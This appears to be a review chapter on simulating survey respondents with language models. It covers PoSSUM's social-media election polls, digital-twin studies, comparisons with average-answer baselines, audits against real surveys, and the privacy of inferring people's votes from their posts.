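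An error of 6 points is close to FiveThirtyEight's 5, and Cerina and Duch describe the result as on par with the state of the art. But the last row of the table uses no 2020 surveys or tweets. It shifts each state's 2016 result by the same amount, the true national change since then. Nobody could have made that prediction before the election, because the national change wasn't known yet, but it shows how much of a state's result can be predicted from the previous one.

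GPT-3.5 Turbo had another advantage that a live poll would not have. Its training data runs to September 2021, so it probably included the election result. Cerina and Duch consider it far-fetched that the model would adjust its labels to reproduce that result, since it labels one user at a time and has no information that the labels will be used in a poll. But even without such an adjustment, the model might lean toward Biden when a user from Georgia is hard to classify, because its training data showed that Biden won the state.

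### Fifty of 51 in 2024

The 2024 polls avoid this problem because GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. Cerina conducted the last poll, of 1,054 X users, from October 17 to 26. It put the Republicans' probability of winning at 0.65 and predicted the correct winner in Washington, DC, and every state except Nevada.

PoSSUM's 50 correct calls are less impressive than they sound, because repeating each state's 2020 winner would have given 45. The other six states all switched from Biden to Trump, and PoSSUM got five of them right. All six had been close in 2020, so assuming the same shift in every state is nearly enough to predict them. PoSSUM estimated that the national lead had moved 2.5 points toward the Republicans since 2020. Applying that shift to every state's official 2020 result also gives 50 correct calls, with Michigan wrong instead of Nevada.

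The poll got the direction of the national change right in a race that many people considered a toss-up, but it estimated less than half of the actual 5.9-point change.

The size of the errors is a harder test than the number of winners predicted correctly. PoSSUM's typical error in the Republican lead was 7.3 points across all states, while repeating each state's 2020 lead would have given an error of about 5 points, by the official returns. In the seven swing states, PoSSUM's error was around 3 points, compared with almost 4 for repeating 2020. Most of its large misses were in safe states, where the statistical model pulled the estimates toward the middle. Even among the swing states, though, its estimates did not show which were more Republican (the rank correlation with the results was negative). PoSSUM's 90% ranges contained the true lead only 61% of the time.

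Cerina also compared PoSSUM with established pollsters, each time using only the states that the pollster had covered.

| Pollster | PoSSUM's typical error compared with the pollster's |
|---|---|
| CNN/SSRS | 3.3 points lower |
| Washington Post/George Mason | 1.8 lower |
| YouGov | 1.1 lower |
| New York Times/Siena | 0.5 lower |
| Morning Consult | 0.6 higher |
| Trafalgar | 0.7 higher |
| Emerson | 1.4 higher |
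| ActiVote | 2.1 higher |
| AtlasIntel | 2.2 higher |

This puts PoSSUM at about the level of an average pollster. The comparison uses each pollster's latest poll in a state since July 25, so some may have been months old by election day, while PoSSUM's was less than three weeks old. Pollsters also tend to work in competitive states, where PoSSUM was most accurate. Most pollsters underestimated Trump in 2024, and the highest-rated ones did so by more than PoSSUM did, which helps explain why it beat several well-known pollsters.

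#### Kennedy voters and Hispanic voters

PoSSUM made its worst errors on small parties and particular groups. Across all five polls, it overestimated Robert F. Kennedy Jr. by 3.6 points and Cornel West by 3. In Wisconsin, where the independents and small parties together got less than 1% of the vote, it gave West between 1.5% and 4.8%.

Cerina offers several explanations but has not tested them. The searches included the candidates' names, so they may have picked up too many enthusiasts. GPT-4o's training data ended when third-party candidates were still polling well, before Kennedy endorsed Trump but stayed on the ballot in many states. If the outdated training data is the cause, the model's answers were based partly on information from 2023, which the recent posts were supposed to prevent.

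Among Hispanic voters, other polls showed a swing of 18.9 points toward the Republicans, while PoSSUM showed 1.1. Cerina suspects that GPT-4o labeled many Republican-leaning Hispanic users as white, because they didn't look stereotypically Hispanic and because the model associates minorities with not voting Republican. The users still labeled Hispanic would then be more Democratic, and post-stratification would weight them up to represent all Hispanic voters. Cerina attributes PoSSUM's errors in Nevada and Arizona to its estimates for this group (it called Arizona correctly but got the size of the lead wrong).

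The method did much better with Black voters. It showed a swing of 8.7 points, compared with 8.4 in other polls and 0.5 in YouGov's.

It is still uncertain whether PoSSUM can track changes in opinion during a campaign. Cerina tested whether its estimates rose and fell with the polling average, but the result was inconclusive because there were only five polls of about 1,000 users each and the average was noisy. In the 2020 study, Cerina and Duch's ten-tweet estimates tracked FiveThirtyEight's daily average well for the Democrats (correlation 0.83) but poorly for the Republicans (0.2).

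### How much the posts contributed

It is hard to say how much of PoSSUM's accuracy came from the posts, because the 2020 election results entered the procedure at almost every stage:

- Some of the prompts told GPT-4o how the user's state had voted in 2020.
- The quotas required the right mix of 2020 voters, as inferred by the model.
- The regression used both the user's inferred 2020 vote and the state's 2020 result.
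- The population table used for post-stratification included 2020 votes, adjusted to match the official count.

Most people vote for the same party twice in a row, so a procedure that starts with the right number of Trump and Biden voters from the last election in each state will get close to the right result even if the posts add very little. The posts can help show who has switched parties, who will stay home and who will vote after skipping the last election.

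Cerina raises the same doubt but doesn't settle it. GPT-4o might have done equally well if given only people's demographics, as in the original silicon samples. Running the whole procedure with and without the posts would test this, but it is too late to do so properly for 2024 because OpenAI has since changed GPT-4o, and a newer model's training data may include the result. Even during the campaign, Cerina had to keep using the May version because later versions too often refused to infer social media users' traits.

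The 2020 study provides some evidence that how the tweets are read affects accuracy. Cerina and Duch used the same statistical model for every sample, and most of the users labeled by the workers were also in the ten-tweet GPT sample, but the typical error was 11 points with the workers' labels and 6 with GPT-3.5 Turbo's. They also measured how much of the difference between states in the swing since 2016 each version explained. A uniform national swing would explain none of it. The ten-tweet version explained 22% for the Democrats and 45% for the Republicans, compared with 13% and 8% for the workers' labels and about 62% for both parties for FiveThirtyEight.

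So better labels gave better estimates. This doesn't show that estimates are more accurate with tweets than without them, particularly because GPT-3.5 Turbo could have known the election result, while the workers, who labeled in October and early November 2020, mostly could not. The closest experiment to that comparison is in *SocioVerse*, where removing users' posts made little difference to the error. PoSSUM may be different, but nothing in its published results suggests that posts contribute much more there.

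### Simulated polls of the 2026 midterms

Two teams tested newer simulations on the November 2026 US midterm elections. Neither used social media posts, so these tests show how well simulated voters perform without such posts.

*Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, which the polling company Verasight published two weeks after the vote, covers 14 competitive Senate races. Verasight drew 1,000 personas per state from a detailed population table that it had matched to the 2024 results and to recent figures on party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol then estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. Verasight froze the estimates five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

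| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the lead | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean | 5.7 too Republican | 3.8 too Republican |
| Winners called | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

With only fourteen races, one more correct winner means little. It is more informative that the estimates were too favorable to the party that had won in 2024, since a population table based on that year can't reflect what happened afterward. The simulation got the direction of most differences between groups right but made them too small. It did worst with young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. GPT-3 had the same trouble with independents in the first silicon samples, so several generations of better models haven't fixed the problem.

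The academic test erred in the other direction. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) simulated one week of polling for the House elections. Cerina and Duch are among the co-authors, but this time the personas had invented biographies and memories of major events, and some also received news. The simulated Democratic lead was 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. These richer personas favored the Democrats more than personas with only demographics did. The polls supported a shift in that direction, but a much smaller one.

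In the same election year, one result was almost 6 points too Republican and the other was 10 points more Democratic than the polls. These opposite differences make it hard to correct simulated polls with a fixed adjustment.

Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* makes much the same objection as the anonymous reviewer whom Cerina quotes, that simulations collect no new information from people. This applies fully to Verasight's personas but less to PoSSUM, which gathers new information about real people, even if little of it ends up in the estimate.

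#### Who sells what

Verasight makes its money from surveys of human panels, so it has a commercial interest in simulated voters doing badly. However, its estimates were fixed before the vote, and anyone can compare them with the results.

StatSocial has the opposite interest, because it sells digital twins that it says are based on the real online behavior of more than 100 million US adults. This is the commercial product most similar to the methods here. StatSocial's *The proof behind the panel* (2026) claims an average error of 3.3 points over 30 studies, compared with 5 to 6 points for typical online panels that people sign up for. It also advertises "probability-panel accuracy", though it gives an error of 1 to 3 points for probability panels, which recruit people at random.

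Its main example is the 2024 popular vote, where the twins gave Trump 49.2% and Harris 49.1%. StatSocial lists the actual shares as 49.9% and 48.4%, so each figure is off by 0.7 points. The twins had Trump ahead by 0.1 points instead of 1.5, an error of 1.4 points in the lead. A bigger problem is that the sheet doesn't say when the twins "voted" or which model answered for them. If they voted after the election, the model may have had access to the result. The other benchmarks have a similar problem because they come from published sources, such as Pew and Gallup, that may be in the model's training data. The sheet also doesn't explain how the 30 studies were chosen or include a baseline without the behavioral data, so the 3.3 points can't show that the online behavior helped.

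### Polled without being asked

People can refuse to take part in an ordinary poll, but a poll like PoSSUM uses their social media accounts without their knowledge. Cerina presents this as an advantage, calling the method unobtrusive because it needs no cooperation and people can't tailor their answers to an interviewer.

Cerina and Duch describe social media opinions as "volunteered by, rather than solicited from, individuals". This describes Dana's post about the union vote well, but not what the model produces from it. Dana volunteered a view on one union at one hospital, and the researcher gets a record of Dana's probable race, income, past vote and next vote. The published poll contains only percentages, but calculating them requires first building such a record for each account.

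Inferred votes are sensitive even when no one misuses them. Mainz, Sønderholm and Uhrenfeldt (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and the secret ballot*, argue that the secret ballot now protects people less well from being shunned or punished for their vote, because someone with enough data can infer many people's votes. If the inference is wrong, a person could suffer the same treatment for a vote they never cast. The Council of Europe's *Right to Privacy and Data Protection* puts political opinions in a specially protected category of personal data and states that the collection of data on voters' preferences should go no further than its stated purpose requires.

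In *The democratic ethics of artificially intelligent polling* (2025), Cerina and Rouméas respond to the privacy objection and to worries that polls interfere with independent judgment, encourage tactical voting and can be manipulated. They argue that the predictive power of AI polls, including their unusually fine detail, is potentially good for electoral democracy. That is a reason to want such polls, but it doesn't give Dana a way to refuse, and the privacy objection is about that same fine detail.

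## Experiments on how much personal information improves predicted answers

Simulations built from posts have rarely done much better than those built from a few demographic facts. Either most people's posts contain too little about them, or language models can't predict a person's answers even from good evidence. To find out which, researchers have given models much better evidence, such as a two-hour interview or hundreds of the person's earlier survey answers.

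Some of the results carry over to posts. If a model can't predict someone's answer to a survey question from a long interview and dozens of related survey answers, it is unlikely to predict it from their posts.

These accuracy figures don't apply to predictions from social media posts, because participants answered planned questions on many subjects and were talking to researchers, not followers. They also reported their own age, income and party, so the model didn't have to guess them. For most people and most questions, the results are closer to an upper limit on the accuracy of predictions from posts than to a forecast of it. But someone who posts about gun laws every day may reveal more about that subject than an interview would.

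### Interviews and earlier answers

In the summer of 2024, Park and colleagues had 1,052 American adults talk to an AI voice interviewer for about two hours each. The interviewer followed a script that sociologists had written for another project, covering life stories, work, health, money, religion and politics, and asked its own follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. Participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire and played five games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

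In the revised version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 received a person's transcript, the person's other survey answers, or both, and answered up to four questions at a time as that person. The researchers dropped 27 of the 177 survey questions because the interviewer had asked almost the same thing, such as whether the person was married. The table shows the results for the other 150, and its third column shows whether a method needs other people's real answers to the question it is predicting.

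| Method | Correct answers | Needs others' answers to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.2% | No |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | Yes |
| Claude with a paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | No |
| Claude with demographics | 60.4% | No |
| Claude with earlier survey answers | 69.3% | No |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% | No |
| Claude with both | 72.8% | No |
| Decision trees trained on survey answers | 72.6% | Yes |
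| Qwen3.5-27B trained on interviews and survey answers | 75.2% | Yes |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | – |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone scores about 20 points below people's consistency with their own earlier answers. Demographics closed 1 point of that gap, interviews closed 10, and interviews plus survey answers closed 13.5, or about two-thirds. Rich information about a person helps, but the paragraph people wrote about themselves did not, which is a bad sign for simulations that rely mainly on a user's profile text.

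The decision trees are an ordinary statistical model and don't use a language model. For each survey question, the researchers trained a set of trees on about 840 participants to predict a person's answer from their answers to other questions, then applied the trees to the remaining participants. The predictions were about as accurate as Claude's with both sources. Trees trained on 200 people reached 69.8%, about the same as Claude with a two-hour interview.

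A researcher who has already asked 200 people a question may therefore not need a language model to predict how others would answer it. The language model is more useful for new questions, because it doesn't need anyone's answers to them. It is also much better than the trees at using text. When the researchers converted the interviews into numbers and trained the trees on them, accuracy was only 61.6%, no better than the 62.1% that the trees reached with five demographic facts. This advantage matters for predicting answers from posts, which are also text.

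#### Where the 85% figure comes from

The study is best known for reporting that simulated people were 85% as accurate as the people themselves. This figure comes from the first version, which used GPT-4o and all 177 questions. The simulations matched 68.85% of people's answers, and people repeated 81.25% of their own:

68.85 / 81.25 = 0.85

So the simulations got about 69% of the answers right, not 85%. On the same scale, simulations based only on demographics scored 71%.

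After the researchers removed the 27 overlapping questions, GPT-4o scored 83% with interviews. Claude Opus 5.5, which is two years newer, scored 88% with interviews and 92% with both sources. But Claude improved on GPT-4o by about as much when both models had only demographics, so the interviews did not become more useful with the newer model. Compared with demographics alone, interviews raised the share of correct answers by 9.4 points with GPT-4o and 9.0 points with Claude.

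Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behavior, after collecting the data but before revising the paper.

### What the interviews contained

To see where the accuracy came from, the researchers had Claude read 200 transcripts and judge whether each one stated the person's answer to a survey question, implied it, or did neither. On average, a transcript stated the answers to 10.5% of the questions and implied the answers to another 31%.

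| Type of question | Stated | Stated or implied |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and behavior | 32% | 70% |
| Descriptions of oneself | 16% | 72% |
| Political attitudes and votes | 2% | 26% |
| Social and moral attitudes | 1% | 24% |

Some of the inferences were nearly certain, such as that a person who has been on disability for 17 years probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Others were much looser, such as inferring someone's view of the death penalty from a remark about being very liberal. On questions whose answers the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied, Claude still did about 5 points better with the interview than with demographics, so it may have also picked up weaker hints.

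Although the interviewer asked everyone about their political views, a reader could find or infer answers to only about a quarter of the political questions. Ordinary posts probably cover fewer, because nobody asks follow-up questions.

When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each interview transcript, leaving roughly 1,300 words, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so about three-quarters of the gain over demographics remained. But a random fifth of a broad interview still covers many subjects, while 1,300 words of social media posts might cover only one, such as football.

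Accuracy kept improving for longer when the added information was survey answers. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) simulated 500 members of a long-running German household survey with three small open models. They started with 38 basic facts per person and added as many as 728 other answers in four equal steps. They gave partial credit for near misses on questions with ordered answers. Averaged over all setups, accuracy rose by 5.2 points, and nearly all of the gain came from the second and third steps. It made no clear difference whether they first added the questions on which people differ most or picked questions at random.

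Each of the three models was also more accurate when it received all 728 original questions and answers than when it received a written summary of them. One participant had said that a statement about getting annoyed "does not apply at all", the lowest of six options. The summary recorded only that she does not get annoyed, not how strongly she rejected the statement. Park and colleagues lost only 0.7 points by summarizing the interviews as bullet points, perhaps because spoken answers don't use an exact scale that a summary could leave out.

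Richer information did not improve predictions in the money games, such as one where players decide how much of a sum to give to a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude's average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People's descriptions of themselves, in an interview or online, may reveal little about how they act when money is at stake.

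### Digital twins in 19 new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test with participants from Twin-2K-500, who had already answered more than 500 questions, including personality tests, reasoning tests and questions about money. Of these participants, 1,784 returned for 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes in total. The studies covered subjects such as whether people would share a news article, apply for a certain job or accept an algorithm in hiring. GPT-4.1 (the April 2025 version) then acted as each person's digital twin and answered the same questions.

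The researchers measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If a person chose 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin chose 6, the twin scored 0.83. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which shows whether people who gave higher answers tended to have twins that did too.

| What the twin was based on | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
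|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding hundreds of answers to the demographic facts raised accuracy by 0.002, which could be chance. It did raise the correlation, and Peng and colleagues give an example of how that can happen with little change in accuracy. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. With demographics alone, the model predicts 3 for both. With their full records, it predicts 3 and 5. All four predictions are off by one point, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

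The researchers also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 that they trained on the earlier answers. The standard GPT-4.1, with its randomness setting at zero, produced the highest correlation, 0.232.

#### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins differed from people.

| Distortion | Example |
|---|---|
| Too little individuality | The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. |
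| Stereotyping | A twin with the full record answered more like a twin with only the person's demographics than like the person. |
| Unequal accuracy | Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. |
| Ideological bias | Twins were more likely than their humans to believe that people can be trusted, and they were more accepting of algorithms in hiring. |
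| Too much rationality | On questions with correct answers, twins tended to show perfect knowledge where people made mistakes. |

*AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a Scimex news release about the study, illustrates stereotyping with a twin that answers like the average woman instead of a particular woman.

The first two distortions are partly unavoidable. Predictions that stay close to the average always vary less than real answers, and two such predictions will usually be closer to each other than either is to a real person's answer. The last two are more worrying for surveys because they shift the average, and a larger sample of twins won't correct an error that every twin shares, such as being too trusting.

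People have an irrational tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected. The twins reproduced this tendency in a classic experiment, which the model's training data probably described, but not in a new one that the researchers had designed. A simulation that reproduces famous findings may therefore still fail on new questions, where researchers would most want to use it.

### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

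Park and colleagues report that their simulations match people's answers almost as well as people reproduce their own, while Peng and colleagues report that their digital twins predict answers barely better than a model with no personal information. The two studies used different measures of success, points of comparison, and prediction tasks.

The first version of the study by Park and colleagues reported correlations across questions for each person, which tend to be much higher than the correlations across people that Peng and colleagues used. The revised version reports both. Claude's predictions of the Big Five traits from interviews correlated with people's own scores at 0.83 across the five traits within each person, but the same predictions correlated at 0.56 across people on each trait.

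This explains only part of the difference. On survey questions with ordered answers, the correlation across people was still 0.57 for interviews, though Park and colleagues used a type of correlation that tends to be somewhat higher than the usual one.

The two studies use different baselines, which exaggerates the difference between their results. The 85% figure compares a simulation with the person's own consistency, so the result looks nearly perfect. Peng and colleagues compare their twins with a model that has no personal information, so the gain looks tiny. Their accuracy measure also leaves little room for improvement, because it gives partial credit for near misses and even random answers score 0.629. Even when both studies use demographics as the baseline, though, detailed personal information adds 9 to 12 points in one and almost nothing in the other.

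The two studies' results probably differ mainly because their prediction tasks differed. Park and colleagues used interviews about people's lives and opinions, or answers from the same survey, to predict their answers to long-standing survey questions on those subjects. Peng and colleagues used personality and reasoning tests to predict people's reactions to things they had never seen before. A person's score on a reasoning test is little help in predicting whether they will share a certain article.

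The German study supports this explanation. Kinzinger and Hartmann also calculated correlations across people, and their best was 0.59, even though their models were small. They had picked the test questions at random from the same survey as the personal information, so the models usually had related answers to draw on for a question about someone's housing or job. The results from the money games also support it. When Park and colleagues used interviews to predict who would give more than others in each game, the correlation was only 0.11, lower than the twins' average.

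Differences between models probably matter less. GPT-4o is older than GPT-4.1, yet it gained as much from interviews as Claude Opus 5.5 did.

Peng and colleagues also objected that outsiders couldn't tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. In response, Park and colleagues have since removed the 27 near-duplicates, which lowered their interview simulations' scores by about 3 points.

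They also repeated some of the tests for distortions. With only demographics, Claude's answers matched those of a model with no personal information 75% of the time and the real person's answers 61% of the time. With interviews and survey answers, they matched the model's 64% of the time and the person's 73% of the time. So relevant information can make a simulation more like the person than like a generic respondent. Across eight measures, this information typically removed about half of the distortion, but it did not reduce excessive rationality in the money games.

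### When the average answer does better

If the average answer to a survey question is known, it can be used as the prediction for every respondent. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, August 2026) compared this method with published simulations from four datasets, including the 19 twin studies, Twin-2K-500 and the election data that Argyle and colleagues used. Predicting the average was more accurate in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale.

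To see what the simulations missed, the researchers split each answer into parts. Suppose people rate labor unions at 4 out of 7 on average, and Dana rates them at 6. The difference of two points could have three sources:

- Half a point because Dana gives most things high ratings.
- One point because of Dana's view of unions in particular.
- Half a point of chance, which would disappear if Dana answered many times and the researchers averaged the answers.

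Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, which let Ahn and colleagues estimate where the variation around the average answers came from. They attributed 6% to people's general tendency to answer high or low, 55% to stable views on particular questions, and 39% to chance. The language model's predictions captured only about a tenth of these stable views, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions captured 58%.

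So most of the model's error came from stable opinions that it failed to predict from hundreds of answers to other questions, rather than from randomness in people's answers.

Arithmetic helps explain how a simulation can contain real information about people and still lose to the average. Let *r* be the correlation between predictions and answers across people, and *s* the spread of the predictions divided by the spread of people's answers. If the predictions are right on average, their mean squared error, relative to the error from predicting the average for everyone, is

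1 + s² − 2rs

The relative error is below 1 only if *s* is less than twice *r*. In the 19 twin studies, *r* was about 0.21 and *s* was typically 0.63, so the relative error is about 1.13. The twins varied less than real people do, but still too much given how little the model could tell about each person. Shrinking every prediction toward the average would reduce the error but make the twins even more alike.

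A researcher who wants to replace a survey can't use the average instead of a simulation, because calculating it requires real people's answers to the same question. The result is still a useful warning that a simulation can score 75% for accuracy while containing almost nothing specific to the person.

This also doesn't apply to every simulation. In Park and colleagues' study, predictions based on interviews scored 10 points higher than guessing the most common answer. They scored exact matches instead of distance, but it probably matters more that the interviews were more relevant to the questions.

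The language models also did not use all the useful evidence. Ahn and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the same records, together with other participants' answers to each question. In the twin studies, it explained 9.0% of the variation around the averages, compared with 4.4% for the language model. In Twin-2K-500, it explained 15.4%, compared with 5.3%. Park and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap. With survey answers alone, Claude was 3.3 points less accurate than the decision trees, and it matched them only when it also had the interviews.

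### Which survey questions are easier to predict

Accuracy varies at least as much between survey questions as between methods. Ahn and colleagues found an extreme case in Twin-2K-500. The model's predictions of people's stable views accounted for 13.4% of the variation around the average on ten questions about support for policies, but 0.4% on 29 other questions. People's views were about equally stable on both sets, so the difference came from how well the model could predict those views from the records.

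#### Common answers and rare ones

Jia and colleagues, who simulated members of the Dutch LISS panel, also studied what makes a question predictable. When given people's most relevant earlier answers, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 matched 51% to 54% of their answers, so the choice among these models made little difference.

The question made much more difference. The best predictor of whether GPT-5.4 would be right was how much people's answers to the question varied, followed by the number of answer options and how common the person's answers usually were. The models were most accurate on questions that most people answer the same way and least accurate for people who often gave rare answers. Accuracy was similar for men and women, and across age groups and household types.

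Questions with little variation in their answers are easier to predict because the most common answer is right for nearly everyone. High accuracy on such a question therefore doesn't show that the model learned anything about the person. In the German study, a full record raised accuracy by only 2.2 points on the easiest third of questions, which Qwen 3 already answered well without personal information, and by 8.6 points on the hardest third.

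Rare answers are hard to predict even with good evidence. Suppose 5% of people hold a certain view, and a model finds a clue that is five times as common among those people as among everyone else. The chance that this person holds the view is then

(0.05 × 5) / (0.05 × 5 + 0.95) = 0.21

The best single prediction is still that the person doesn't hold the rare view, so a model that picks one answer will miss nearly everyone who does.

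Accuracy also depends on the topic of the question. In the Dutch study, the simulated answer shares were closest to the real ones for family and household, politics and values, and religion and ethnicity, and furthest off for personality, leisure and social life. Jia and colleagues suggest that answers on the more accurate topics depend on stable facts and values that the records already contain, while answers on the less accurate ones depend on personal experience.

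#### From 67% to 23% in Taiwan

Ku, Liu and colleagues (July 2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, show more directly how much predictions depend on a person's other answers. They used a survey of 1,206 people conducted after Taiwan's 2024 election. After leaving out people with too many missing answers, they tested the predictions on about 600 people per question. Three open models, Qwen3.5 27B, gpt-oss 120B and Gemma3 27B, received five demographic facts about each person and that person's answers to 28 questions, then predicted the answers to 14 others. The prompt also included the share of the population choosing each option.

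The best language model, Qwen3.5, predicted 52.1% of answers correctly. Giving everyone the most common answer was correct 46.6% of the time. A random forest, a statistical model trained on about 960 people from the same survey, was correct 58.3% of the time. The table shows the average of the three language models for some of the questions.

| Survey question | Options | Related answers in the prompt | Language models | Random forest |
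|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which party would best improve welfare? | 5 | Two on the parties' competence | 67% | 66% |
| Did the government handle COVID-19 well? | 4 | One on the government's performance | 63% | 66% |
| How much do you care about the election? | 4 | Whether the person voted and followed the campaign | 52% | 60% |
| Would a strong leader who ignores parliament be good? | 5 | One on democracy | 47% | 51% |
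| How will the economy do next year? | 5 | One on the economy | 44% | 52% |
| How much do you like the governing party? | 11 | Two ratings of parties | 30% | 41% |
| Should Taiwan move toward independence or unification? | 11 | National identity, and views on the pace of each | 23% | 56% |

The answer to the welfare question is easy to predict because the person's other answers nearly determine it. The model is given the person's party and which party they consider more competent in other areas, and people tend to prefer the same party on most issues. Views on the government's handling of the pandemic also follow party lines.

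The person's other answers are much less useful for predicting what they expect from next year's economy. Someone can think the economy did badly last year and expect it either to recover or to get worse. Views on strong leaders are also only loosely tied to party, and a single answer about democracy isn't enough to predict them.

The models predicted answers about independence from China poorly, even though it is the most important political divide in Taiwan and the prompt included three closely related answers. Part of the problem is that the scale runs from 0 to 10 and only an exact match counts. A model may correctly predict that someone leans toward independence but still choose 2 when the person chose 3. The rating of the governing party has the same problem, and the models matched only 30% of those answers even though the subject is highly partisan.

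The scale can't be the whole explanation, because the random forest matched 56% of answers on independence. The forest's answers varied less than people's, while Qwen3.5's and gpt-oss's varied more. The forest had probably learned which points on the scale people with certain views usually choose, while the language models spread their guesses more widely. Ku and colleagues also considered whether safety training makes models hesitate on such a sensitive subject. The evidence is mixed, since removing that training made gpt-oss less accurate on this question (from 28% to 19%) and Gemma3 more accurate (from 12% to 19%).

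Political answers are sometimes harder to predict than others. In the 19 twin studies, the correlations were lower than average for political questions and for questions where people want to make a good impression. One of those studies asked what people think of donors who give to both parties, and a person's own party doesn't determine that opinion.

This means that the accuracy of simulations from posts depends on the survey question as well as on the topics a person posts about. Before simulating any answers, a researcher could sort the questions for each user by whether the posts state the answer, imply it or do neither, much as Park and colleagues had Claude do with the interviews. The researcher could then report accuracy separately for each group of questions.

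## Simulated samples tested against real surveys, and whether the errors can be corrected

Researchers can also test a whole silicon sample by giving it the same questionnaire as a high-quality survey and comparing the results, overall and by group. Most personas in these audits list demographic facts, sometimes with a few survey answers, and almost none contain social media posts. The results still matter for simulations from posts, because when someone's posts don't address a question's subject, a model has to rely on the same assumptions about groups that these audits test.

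### What the audits found

In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, September 2026), the Pew Research Center compared its own polls with digital twins whose personas came from a list of profile variables. The researchers also examined how the results changed with the AI model. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. They also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal (chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*).

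The review *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) reports the size of the error in what is almost certainly the same audit. Across nearly 300 questions from three recent American Trends Panel questionnaires, the simulated answer shares were off by about 12 percentage points on average. A random sample of only about 11 people would be about as accurate on a question that splits the public in half.

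Pew runs a large human panel and believes that measuring public opinion requires speaking to the public, so it isn't a neutral judge. But academic researchers have found similar problems. Ratto (December 2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, had three leading language models answer as groups defined by sex, age, education, race, income and employment. The real answers came from ten high-quality surveys in the United States and Canada, on seven topics from health to crime. The models' answers were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer.

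A model can be less accurate than using the average for every group, even when it correctly identifies which group is more in favor. In this invented example, the model is right to put women above men but makes the difference five times too large.

| | Men in favor | Women in favor | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real survey | 48% | 52% | – |
| Survey average for both groups | 50% | 50% | 2 points |
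| Model | 40% | 60% | 8 points |

The survey average is a demanding baseline because it is known only after the survey has been done. But it is the right baseline for judging whether a model captures any of the differences between groups, and those differences are often the reason for simulating the groups.

The newest models can beat this baseline, though not for every group. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (November 2026) tested eleven GPT and Claude models on twenty groups and rated each simulation by how many real respondents would give an equally accurate estimate. Using the survey's overall result as the estimate for every group was as accurate as surveying 15 members of the group. Without any survey results, the models' estimates were equivalent to surveying between 6 members (GPT-6-luna) and 27 (Claude Fable 5.2). For broad groups such as men and women, whose views are close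 to the average, the overall result was equivalent to surveying 179 members and the best model only 34.

Simulations sometimes compress the differences between groups instead of exaggerating them. Ratto found that the models exaggerated differences on some topics and compressed them on others, and rarely reproduced which groups differed most. Verasight, the polling company that tested simulated voters in the 2026 midterms, found compression in an experiment with digital twins. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, it reports that a system called THESEUS pulled every party's results toward an even split. The overall results were off by 6.6 points, but the error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents.

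Overall results can look better than group results because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans favor a policy, and a simulation shows 65% and 35%, it is off by 15 points for both parties. If the parties are the same size, it still gets the overall figure of 50% right. Verasight had seen the same pattern in its first test, which it summarizes in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (2026). On frequently asked political questions, the overall results were within four points of the real ones, while the errors for groups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest.

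Some results are more favorable. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* cites a 2026 study in which models that directly estimated answer shares on several Pew surveys did better than historical averages, though they still made errors about the parties. It also cites one based on Eurobarometer, a set of European surveys, in which some models reproduced overall and group patterns but often didn't match individuals' answers.

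### Groups reduced to stereotypes

The models that Ratto tested were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. On specific questions, they exaggerated differences by education, sex and race, but erased differences in what people reported about their lives, such as whether they could get services. Together, these errors are a problem for anyone planning public services. If 30% of poor people and 10% of rich people can't get a doctor's appointment, and the model gives 20% for both, the simulated survey will show no inequality.

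Different models also sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. Verasight found that combining models didn't help in its tests of THESEUS, even though averaging several models might cancel some of these errors.

Another problem is that accuracy at one level of grouping may not carry over to another. Li, Li and Qiu (2025) found this in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, which tested GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 on questions about abortion and unauthorized immigration. A model might be fairly accurate about women, for example, but not about smaller groups of women, such as young women without a degree or older women with one.

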